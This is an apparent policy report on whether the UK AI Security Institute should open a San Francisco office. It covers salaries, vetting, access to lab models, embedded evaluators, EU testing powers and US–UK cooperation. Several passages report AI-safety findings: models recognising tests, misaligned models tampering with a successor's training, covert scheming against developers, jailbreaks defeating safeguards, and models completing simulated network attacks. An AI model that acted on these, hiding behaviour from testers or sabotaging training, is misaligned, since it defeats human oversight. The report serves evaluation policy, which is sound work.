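- What would a lab do if Britain required testing by law? It could comply, delay its British release or move staff elsewhere, and the case for a statute depends heavily on which.

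## Whether an overseas office recruits people London could not

The hiring argument depends on there being researchers who would work for AISI in San Francisco but not in London. Advertised pay, vetting rules and AISI's record give some idea of who they could be.

### What the work pays

In 2026 AISI advertised for research engineers in London at £85,000 to £135,000. The engineers would build and run tests of large models, write safety benchmarks and help with research into how models work internally. AISI reaches this pay by adding a technical allowance to an ordinary civil service salary. In its July 2026 advertisement *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, the allowance makes up £70,395 of the £145,000 salary at the top level.

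The labs pay roughly two and a half to three times as much. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* role pays $350,000 to $500,000 in San Francisco, and OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* role pays $295,000 to $445,000, both with equity.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, says on its *Careers* page that its base salaries are competitive with those of the top labs. It offers $285,548 to $428,581 for an engineer with at least eight years' experience (METR, 2026). The job includes running Inspect, the testing software that AISI wrote. A British office would therefore have to compete for people who know AISI's software with an employer that pays more than twice as much.

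The American government's pay is the closest match to AISI's. In December 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's notice *Apply on USAJobs* offered $120,579 to $195,200 for a research scientist at CAISI, AISI's American counterpart. The research organisation RAND also advertises AI security posts in San Francisco at $118,500 to $261,400, so AISI would not be the only employer in the city asking people to accept much less than a lab would pay.

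The labs' London salaries are just as far above AISI's. Built In's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists £260,000 to £370,000 for the London version of Anthropic's San Francisco job, and Anthropic offers £250,000 to £270,000 for another research post paid in pounds. The table converts pounds at an assumed rate of $1.35. The ranges cover different levels of experience, so they are only a rough guide.

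| Employer and place | Advertised yearly pay | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, London | £85,000–£135,000 | $115,000–$182,000 |
| CAISI, Washington or San Francisco, from NIST | $120,579–$195,200 | same |
| METR, Berkeley | $285,548–$428,581 | same |
| OpenAI, San Francisco | $295,000–$445,000 plus equity | same |
| Anthropic, San Francisco | $350,000–$500,000 plus equity | same |
| Anthropic, London, from Built In | £260,000–£370,000 | $351,000–$500,000 |

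AISI's pension narrows the gap a little. The employer contributes 28.97% of the base salary, which comes to about £17,900 a year for someone in the middle of the research engineer range. (The research engineer advertisement applies the percentage to the whole £85,000, but the July advertisement and AISI's recruitment page both limit it to the base.)

This gap, which an office would not close, probably puts off more people than the move to London does.

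### CAISI is already hiring there

The US government's CAISI has its own office in the same city. The center has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but is called CAISI here. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on 30 September 2026, it has offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco, expects most people to work in person and employs only US citizens.

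CAISI has struggled to find people. NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026) offered $121,785 to $197,200 for work in San Francisco on the security of AI agents. NIST said in the official notice that it was hiring under a special authority for occupations in which it had "a severe shortage of candidates". The terms may have made hiring harder, since new staff might have to serve a one-year trial period, after which they would lose the job unless the government certified in writing that keeping them served the public interest.

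This is the closest thing to a trial of the British plan, since it involves a government testing body in the same city offering about the same pay. It suggests that being near the labs does not by itself attract enough applicants, although the shortage applied to whole occupations, not to San Francisco in particular. By the end of September 2026, none of CAISI's six teams was hiring. Two months later AISI had no technical vacancies, so for now both bodies may be limited by a lack of open posts rather than a lack of candidates.

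AISI's openness to other nationalities would give it one advantage over CAISI, which cannot employ the many Bay Area researchers who are not US citizens. For example, a Canadian or Indian researcher with American permanent residence could test models for AISI in San Francisco but not for CAISI.

### British vetting assumes British residence

Some of AISI's work requires security vetting, which depends on where a person has lived. For the two lower levels, the Counter Terrorist Check and Security Check, AISI's *Careers* says that people usually need at least two years of recent residence in the UK. For Developed Vetting, which gives regular access to top secret material, they usually need ten or more. Individual posts can be stricter. AISI asked for five years in its July advertisement for a security engineer, a post that needed the Security Check.

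Someone who has lived in Berkeley for the past decade fails all of these tests, even with a British passport. If they move to London, they start to build up UK residence, and after about two years AISI can usually apply for the lower levels of clearance. They never reach that point if they stay in California. AISI could send vetted staff from London, but then the office would not be recruiting anyone new. The wording ("usually", "normally") allows exceptions, and AISI might get a few for people it badly wanted.

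But not every role needs vetting. AISI's 2026 advertisement for a research engineer required only a criminal record check and the baseline check for anyone working with government assets. A California team could probably do much of that job.

The same advertisement shows a barrier that Britain could remove without opening an office abroad. The campaign offered no visa sponsorship and was open mainly to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and Europeans with settled status. An American engineer willing to move to London would normally have been ineligible. AISI's general policy is to sponsor visas for technical staff, so the department could apply that policy to every technical campaign before paying for premises in California.

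AISI's non-technical recruits have to meet the civil service nationality requirements, which most Americans do not. British embassies and consulates get around these requirements by hiring local people on local contracts, and an AISI office would probably have to do the same for its administrators and policy staff.

### Working for a foreign government in the United States

An American who joined such an office would work for a foreign state but have few of a diplomat's privileges. The Vienna conventions on diplomatic and consular relations give the main protections to staff a government sends from home, and much less to citizens and permanent residents of the host country. American staff at a British office would still pay American income tax.

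They would also pay more in Social Security and Medicare taxes than a lab's staff do. A foreign government does not pay the employer's share, so its American employees pay both shares, as if they were self-employed. On a salary of $160,000, this adds roughly $10,000 a year, before a partial deduction. AISI could make up the difference only by raising salaries.

Local staff do have some protection at work. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 shields foreign governments from most lawsuits, but it makes an exception for commercial activity, which can include employing local staff. In *Holden v. Canadian Consulate* (1996), a federal appeals court allowed a former trade promoter at Canada's San Francisco consulate to sue over the loss of her job. Courts are more inclined to grant immunity when an employee does core government work, and it is unclear whether testing models would count.

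AISI would also have a legal problem to settle before its first American employee started. A federal criminal statute requires anyone acting in the United States under a foreign government's direction to notify the attorney general beforehand. It exempts the acknowledged staff of foreign officials unless they are American citizens. For an openly declared research office, complying should be a matter of paperwork, but the requirement might still put off an engineer comparing job offers.

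Non-citizens would face different obstacles, as many work on visas tied to their employer and cannot easily change jobs. METR says it can probably sponsor an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, outside the annual quota. A foreign government's office would have no similarly easy way to hire someone already in California. Permanent residents can take the job, but they may have to give up any official privileges that come with it to keep their residence status.

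The effect on an American's later career is harder to judge. Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which US agencies have used since 2017 to decide who may hold a clearance, treats employment by a foreign government as a possible sign of "foreign preference". This does not disqualify anyone automatically, because officials consider the person's whole record and can take into account that the country poses little risk. Someone who had worked openly for Britain, a close ally, would probably face more questions and a longer wait rather than a refusal.

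Even a delay could matter to the people AISI most wants, those willing to give up a lab salary for public work. Many of their other job options involve US national security agencies. RAND prefers candidates for its San Francisco posts who can obtain a US clearance. A researcher who hoped to work with those agencies later would have a reason to choose RAND or CAISI over AISI.

### Whom AISI has hired and lost

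AISI has recruited well from its London office. AISI says in its research engineer advertisement that its team includes senior researchers from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. It does not say how many came from each lab or where they lived before joining.

AISI's best-known recruits did not have to cross the Atlantic. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind, which is based in London, and Yarin Gal, its former research director, is a professor at Oxford. Their hiring shows that AISI can attract people whom a British lab or university has already brought to the area, but it is little evidence of whether AISI could persuade someone settled in San Francisco to move. Some recruits from OpenAI and Anthropic may have made that move, and where they lived before would be better evidence than the number of staff.

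A Bay Area office might have let AISI keep Irving on staff when he returned there, but he agreed to stay on as an adviser, so AISI still has some of his time. AISI already takes people on secondment, a temporary posting from another employer, and on consulting contracts. Such contracts would suit a senior researcher in Berkeley who wanted to contribute a day a week. AISI would save the rent on an office, though the laws on foreign agents would still apply.

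There is no public count of how many AISI researchers have left for labs, so its retention record is unclear. The temptation is obvious. A London researcher on £110,000 could more than double that salary by moving to Anthropic's office in King's Cross, and a colleague in San Francisco could do the same by moving to its headquarters. Anthropic is not the only employer they might leave for. METR is trying to run more evaluations, and faster, which requires the same skills. An overseas office could therefore bring in good people and lose them again within a year or two, having paid to train them. (The effect of such moves on AISI's independence is a separate matter.)

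### What ten researchers would cost

To show how much depends on pay, a worked example compares the yearly cost of ten researchers in London, ten in London who travel regularly, and ten in San Francisco. It includes two versions of the San Francisco team, with different pay, because nobody knows what AISI would have to pay in California.

The pay figures come from the advertisements:

- London researchers earn £110,000, the middle of AISI's research engineer range. AISI adds 28.97% of a base salary of £61,620 in pension contributions.
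- San Francisco researchers earn either $159,500, the middle of CAISI's range for its agent security post, or $357,000, the middle of METR's range for its engineer.

Employer's National Insurance, the British payroll tax, is 15% of pay above £5,000. The remaining inputs are assumptions:

- The pound is worth $1.35.
- A desk with suitable security costs £15,000 a year in London and £20,000 in San Francisco.
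- A trip between the two cities costs £5,000. London researchers in the travelling team make four trips of two weeks each, and San Francisco researchers make two trips to London.
- Health insurance and retirement contributions add 20% to American salaries.
- The San Francisco office spends £200,000 on administration, payroll and legal advice.

| Yearly cost, £ million | London | London with travel | San Francisco, CAISI pay | San Francisco, METR pay |
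|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 2.64 |
| Pension, insurance and payroll tax | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Desks | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Travel | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Local administration | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Total** | **1.59** | **1.79** | **1.92** | **3.67** |

At government pay, the San Francisco team costs about £330,000 a year more than the London team, but only £130,000 more than the London team that travels. A ten-cent shift in the exchange rate would change the San Francisco total by about £100,000, so the £130,000 difference is too uncertain to matter much. At METR's pay, the San Francisco team costs more than twice as much as the London one. None of the totals includes computing power, the cost of setting up an office or the time London managers would spend on the office.

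AISI could afford any of these, since even the most expensive is about 6% of the average of £60 million a year that the government has set aside for it. Fairness would be a harder problem. At METR's rate, a researcher in San Francisco would earn about £264,000, while a colleague doing the same work in London earned £110,000.

If ten people made four trips each, AISI would have one or two of them in San Francisco at any time, which may be enough for meetings with the labs. But travel, unlike an office, would not help AISI recruit anyone who refuses to live in Britain.

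The cost of each researcher the office adds depends on how many of the ten AISI could not have hired in London. If all ten would have refused London, the office adds ten researchers at about £190,000 each, on CAISI's pay. If seven would have moved to London when pressed, it adds only three. AISI could have employed the other seven in London for £1.11 million, so the three extra researchers cost about £270,000 each. That is close to what Anthropic pays a researcher in London, and AISI might do better to spend the money on higher London salaries.

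### What an unvetted team could do

A team without British clearances could still do a large part of AISI's technical work. It could develop Inspect, write new tests with it, and test open-weight models and commercial models that have already been released. Research on how models work internally, or on controlling those that misbehave, seldom needs secret information. To test unreleased models, the team would need the labs' agreement, as AISI does in London.

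Even testing for dangerous abilities does not always require security clearance. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI is responsible for leading "unclassified evaluations" of risks to national security, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A British team could do the same with published science and ordinary hacking exercises.

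An overseas office could not check a model's answers against classified knowledge of weapons, or base a test on intelligence about what a hostile state's hackers are trying to do. It probably could not run AISI's most sensitive computer systems either, given that AISI requires its security engineers in London to have clearance.

Difficulties arise when open research becomes sensitive. If the San Francisco team found that a new model gives usable advice on making a pathogen more dangerous, specialists in London would have to assess how serious the advice is, and they might classify their assessment. The researchers who found the problem could then be unable to read the assessment, even though they would need it to design the next test.

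## Whether being nearby gives a government a better view of the labs

Outsiders can learn about a lab's models by connecting to them remotely, by reading documents and questioning staff, or by working inside the company. An office in San Francisco would have shortened the trip to OpenAI and Anthropic, but its staff would still have needed permission to enter, just as visitors from London do.

### What each kind of access shows

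Over a remote connection, a tester can give a model tasks and record how it behaves. The tester can learn more if the lab switches off the model's safeguards or includes earlier versions. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers secure access to early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during development. METR, an evaluator based in Berkeley, got deeper access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. A tester can do all this from any city, unless the lab insists that the work be done on its own machines.

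Reviewers can learn what a company knows about a model from documents and interviews. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Reviewers can do this from a distance too, but they have to know what to ask, and the company writes the answers.

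People who work inside a lab can notice things they didn't know to ask about. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, gives several reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why testing the finished model is not enough. A lab uses its models internally long before it releases them, and a misaligned one could do harm in that period, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests may be misleading. Apollo argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The firm was seeking work as an inside evaluator when it wrote this,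 but its point about timing is sound.

METR's history shows that being near the labs provides little access on its own. METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes its disclosure that some of its people have strong social ties to lab employees. Supporters of a British office wanted roughly this position for AISI, but METR still needed the companies' agreement to see their internal models and unpublished documents. AISI's staff would have started with fewer friends at the labs and would have worked for a foreign government.

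### What chance meetings are worth

Supporters could reply that the benefit comes from unplanned conversations, which access agreements don't record. Economists have tried to measure what such conversations are worth to companies.

Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022), in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, used smartphone location data to test whether Silicon Valley firms learn more from each other when their workers meet. They measured learning by patent citations, the references an inventor makes to earlier inventions. The data covered about 50 million phones across the United States from September 2016 to November 2017. They treated a phone's owner as working at a patenting firm if the phone appeared in the firm's building in at least 20 different hours of a month. This gave them about 51,500 workers at 18,360 business sites within 50 miles of Stanford University.

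Two workers from different buildings "met" if both spent at least ten minutes in the same square, about 150 metres across, during the same half hour. Three people from one firm in a café with two from another counted as six meetings. Some phones report their location more often than others, so the economists compared the meetings they saw with the meetings they could have seen:

*meeting probability = observed meetings ÷ possible meetings*

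A possible meeting is any pair of workers, one from each firm, whose phones reported their locations at the same time, wherever they were.

Firms arrange meetings with the people they want to learn from, so a simple correlation between meetings and citations would mislead. The economists therefore looked at meetings between workers from the buildings next door to each firm. If two firms' workers often cross paths because they use the same roads, shops and housing, their neighbours will too. To isolate mostly accidental contact, the economists counted only neighbours in industries that neither cite nor supply each other, and only meetings more than 5 kilometres from either of the original firms.

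They found that removing a quarter of face-to-face meetings in Silicon Valley would reduce citations by about 8%. If a quarter of office workers worked from home, meetings would fall by 17% and citations by 5.2%. Both figures imply that doubling the meetings between two firms would raise citations between them by roughly a fifth.

So chance contact spreads knowledge, and the study area includes San Francisco. Atkin and colleagues warn that their estimates may be too high for other technology hubs, because Silicon Valley is known for this kind of socialising, but that is a reason to put an office in Silicon Valley rather than in another hub.

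The result is harder to apply to officials. Inventors cite inventions already filed for publication, so the workers in the study could often discuss them freely. AISI would most want to hear about unreleased models, which lab employees usually may not discuss. Engineers can also trade useful information with each other, whereas a government tester can offer less in return because it knows mainly what other labs have told it in confidence. The study covers tens of thousands of workers. Five or six officials would have had far fewer chance encounters, though each might have mattered more to a small institute than one more citation does to a large firm.

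Other research suggests that being in the same city may not be close enough. *(Co-)Working in Close Proximity* is a study of 251 startups at one of the largest technology co-working hubs in the United States, which assigned them office space at random. Startups were more likely to adopt a web technology if a close neighbour already used it. The effect faded so quickly that firms more than 20 metres apart on one floor had no more influence on each other than firms on different floors. Socialising seems to have been the main cause. If officials learn the same way, they would learn much more from a desk inside a lab than from an office a mile away.

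Some knowledge spreads with little direct contact. According to *Innovation, Spillovers and Economic Geography* (2025), practical know-how tends to stay local because it depends on context and close cooperation, while knowledge from cutting-edge innovations travels widely. Inventors who move also take their knowledge with them. AISI can read a lab's research from London on the day it is published. It could miss know-how, such as which instructions get the best performance out of a new model, but it can get some of that by hiring people who have worked at the labs, as it already does.

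### How AISI got access to models

Britain got its first promises of access without an office abroad. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, who was offering the AI companies attention and a summit, announced in London that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early or priority access to their models for safety research. The agreement at Bletchley Park that November brought in more companies and governments. Neither agreement specified how long before a release the testers would get a model, or what would happen if they didn't get one.

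By the spring of 2024, Google DeepMind appears to have been the only one of the four major developers to have given AISI the early access they had promised. It was also the only one based in London. This is the best evidence in AISI's history that distance matters, but it is a single case and has another possible explanation, which is that a company with its headquarters in Britain has more reason than a Californian one to keep British ministers happy. An office in San Francisco would have moved the testers closer to OpenAI and Anthropic without giving either company more to lose in Britain.

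The one detailed objection that a company made in public did not mention distance either. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI companies could not jump through hoops in every country and that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute. Opening a British office in California would not have reduced the number of governments asking for tests.

Britain then signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. These also covered matters such as the use of AI in public services, so Britain was negotiating as a possible customer as well as a tester. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it was among the first companies to make voluntary agreements with the two institutes. Such agreements are still voluntary, although AISI now tells potential recruits that it has "priority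 access to top models".

Google DeepMind may have had an advantage in 2024 from being close to AISI, but by the spring of 2026 AISI was also testing models from both of the big San Francisco labs, Anthropic and OpenAI. In April, Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

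AISI responded by building harder simulations, which it calls cyber ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the government's cyber defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), checked the design. The builders followed many of the practices that experts recommend to real companies and, unlike in earlier ranges, did not plant a weak path for models to find.

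AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on the range from 10 to 13 November 2026, before the model's release and with its safeguards against hacking switched off (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
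| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models had reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability.

Location seems to have played no part in this access. AISI was apparently still working from London when OpenAI gave it an unreleased model without safeguards, about a month after the White House's 17-day hold ended. During a 15-hour run, testers mostly wait for the model to finish, which they can do anywhere. If proximity helped at all, it was probably proximity to the NCSC, whose specialists also work in London.

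The result does contain one argument for an office. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". If someone in San Francisco had heard in the summer that OpenAI's next models were much better at hacking, AISI might have built a harder test. But OpenAI's staff would have needed permission to say anything precise, and AISI would have learned little from a vague remark that the next model was much better. A confidential briefing from OpenAI's security team would have been more useful, and the team could have given it by video call.

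The Zero Energy results published so far cover only OpenAI's models. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI says it expects to test other labs' models on such ranges.

### Evaluators who work inside the labs

AISI sees many models, but the labs don't tell it how they train the leading ones. Since the autumn of 2026, a few private organisations have been getting closer to the labs as embedded assessors, outside evaluators with continuing access to a lab's staff and systems. After the Hugging Face incident, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take in such a team, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" at his company.

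Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with several other organisations.

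METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A British official who read the report would therefore have learned METR's conclusions but could not have checked most of the reasons for them.

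OpenAI's scheme, announced on 16 November, has narrower terms. Four organisations are taking part, and each has its own subject and its own restrictions.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
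| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The terms for Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire come from the announcements quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mowshowitz welcomes the scheme but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce, one of the participants, agrees about the access. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the arrangement is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff get six weeks on site, starting in early December, with a handful of models, selected internal tests and a large number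 of transcripts. OpenAI has to approve each of them, and decides whether to grant any further access they ask for. Transluce takes no payment and can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused. It also gives the complete report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Outside researchers were more critical. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI employees' internal Slack messages. She said only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to speak to employees at all. Apollo Research can talk to employees on an approved list, but if anyone else at OpenAI approaches its team, the team has to involve the company before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI replied that assessors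 can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

These rules suggest that officials would not learn much from informal conversations with lab employees. OpenAI has screened Apollo Research's people, signed an agreement with them and given them desks, but it still controls which employees they talk to. The company is unlikely to be more relaxed about its engineers briefing a foreign official who lives nearby.

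The scheme also shows that an evaluator does not have to come from the Bay Area. METR does, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri count Apollo Research as part of the British AI assurance sector around AISI. A six-person Apollo team will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on whether models scheme against their developers and how they behave when they know someone is testing them. That work probably mattered more to OpenAI than where Apollo is based.

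AISI could try to do the same with visiting staff. Apollo Research's project will take about 100 weeks of one person's time. The London team with a travel budget, costed earlier at £1.79 million a year, would spend a combined 80 weeks a year in San Francisco, so it could do most of a project that size in a year if OpenAI agreed. OpenAI would provide the workspace and probably the computers, as it does for Transluce. A British office would give the visitors somewhere to meet and keep their own notes, but they would still have to do the sensitive work at the lab.

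Embedded assessors have the same basic weakness as AISI, because a company can end the arrangement. Gyges, writing a month before Anthropic announced METR's access, objects for this reason to Amodei's comparison of such a team with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Those supervisors get their authority from law, so a bank cannot send them home when it dislikes their findings, whereas Anthropic could take back any power METR has over it. Gyges concludes that METR is no meaningful check at all. That seems too strong as a claim about visibility, since METR has already seen material that no outsider could have obtained from across the bay, and has told the public when Anthropic hid the evidence. But a government that relied on such reports would learn only what the company let the assessors pass on.

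### The European Union's power to evaluate models

The European Union has a legal right to the access that AISI has to negotiate. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if a company's documents are not enough to show that it is following the rules, or to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model could pose such risks if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

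The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, and can ask for source code. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The companies' duties under these rules began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on sale when the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply. Four months of enforcement is too short a period to judge how well the power works or how often the Commission will use it.

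The EU AI Act can already affect what companies write down. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out a single process for assessing both the "catastrophic" risks covered by California's law on frontier AI and the "systemic" risks covered by the EU Act. The process applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to those it uses internally.

However, the power gives officials only some of the access that an embedded assessor might have. Article 92 lets the Commission examine a model, and a separate article lets it demand documents. Neither lets an official work at the company or hear what worries its engineers. The Commission's testers would also face the problem that models may recognise a test, although source code and internal records could help them interpret the results.

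The Commission may also have trouble insisting on an evaluation before a release, because the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, which may happen while the model is still in training. But a notification is much less than AISI received in November, when it had an unreleased model for four days without safeguards. OpenAI agreed to that access, and AISI would have no remedy if OpenAI refused next time. The Commission could compel OpenAI to hand over a model that it sells in Europe, but by then customers would already be using it.

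## Whether an office strengthens cooperation with the United States

OpenAI gave AISI an unreleased model in November 2026. Until a month earlier, the White House had been asking American labs to keep new models from British testers. Britain's early access to models therefore depends on the American government as well as on the labs. When ministers said in 2024 that an office in San Francisco would strengthen relations with the American government, those relations were unusually good.

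### The agreement of April 2024

Michelle Donelan and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed the memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024, and their institutes were to begin work on it immediately (Computing, 2024). GZERO Media's *The US UK forge truce on AI* called it the world's first bilateral agreement on AI safety. The institutes planned at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, according to IET's *US and UK sign landmark agreement to improve safety of AI*.

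The two governments could not promise each other access to unreleased models, because the models belonged to the labs. Their announcement also left open which government would test first. That hardly mattered while the institutes were working together, but by September 2026 the two governments were arguing about it.

The American institute got its own access in August 2024, when it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It planned to work with AISI on suggesting to the companies how to make their models safer.

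### What the joint tests found

The institutes published their first joint pre-deployment test on 19 November 2024. They had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its knowledge of biology, its ability to hack and to develop software and AI, and the strength of its safeguards.

Each institute used its own hacking tests. The American institute gave the model 40 public challenges. The model solved 32.5% of them, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. AISI used 47 challenges, many of them private so that the model could not have seen their answers in training. At the level AISI called "cybersecurity apprentice", the model solved 36%, compared with 29% for the best earlier model. The American institute also found that publicly known jailbreaks usually got past the model's built-in safeguards.

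In December 2024 the institutes reported the results of testing OpenAI's o1 on hacking, biology and software development. It solved 45% of the American institute's 40 hacking challenges, including three in cryptography that no earlier model had solved. The results gave both governments an independent measure of how fast models' hacking skill was improving, though the scores look low now that OpenAI's models complete AISI's hardest simulated network in every finished run.

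The institutes did all this within nine months of signing the memorandum, and AISI probably did its share from London. They shared access and published together, but largely divided the tests between them. An office was not necessary for useful joint work, though it might have helped them build a single set of tests, which is harder to do by video call.

### The international network

The two institutes also worked together in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, overlapping with AISI's own conference in the city. The network's members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, which chaired it.

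American, British and Singaporean testers led a trial exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that every member could run without asking Meta. They found that seemingly minor differences in method could change the results. British and American staff working side by side might remove such differences faster, but a British office in California would not align the methods used in Tokyo or Nairobi with theirs.

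In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name omits the word "safety", as do the new names of the British and American institutes.

### The American institute changes its mission

President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked the executive order on AI that had shaped the American institute's work. The institute's director resigned in February. At a summit in Paris that month, Vice-President JD Vance attacked Europe's planned regulation of AI, and Britain sided with the United States by refusing to sign a declaration that 66 other countries endorsed, according to The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025).

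The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025. He kept it as the labs' main point of contact for voluntary testing and focused its work on national security, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and the abilities of foreign models. He also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". AISI does not regulate anyone, so this instruction was not obviously aimed at it, but AISI's closest partner now had the job of defending American companies against such regulation by governments like Britain's.

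The two institutes kept cooperating anyway. OpenAI reports that both examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, in 2025. CAISI found two security flaws that could have let an attacker take control of the agent's session, and AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse. In September 2025 the two governments signed a technology agreement that included staff exchanges and closer work between the institutes.

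That agreement soon got caught up in trade disputes. Trump appeared to have frozen the talks because of Britain's digital services tax and food safety rules, according to an opinion column in The National (2026). If so, an AI office could hardly have helped, since its staff have no say over food standards.

The American government was also expanding its own testing. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). As a result, Washington depended less on British testers than it might have two years earlier.

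### The export order of June 2026

According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a White House executive order of 2 June 2026 asked labs to submit their models for government testing for 30 days before general release, a period that lobbyists had reportedly reduced from 90. The order was voluntary, but it put the American government ahead of every other tester. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the threshold for deciding which models the order covers is classified, so outsiders cannot tell when the preview applies.

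A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards against uses such as hacking. AISI and the American government had helped to attack those safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and no tester had found a jailbreak that broadly defeated them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

On 12 June Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, from using either model. Because the company could not quickly sort its users by nationality, it switched off both models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

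In his letter, Lutnick said the reason was the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026). A reported jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted the letter. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that rival models would do the same.

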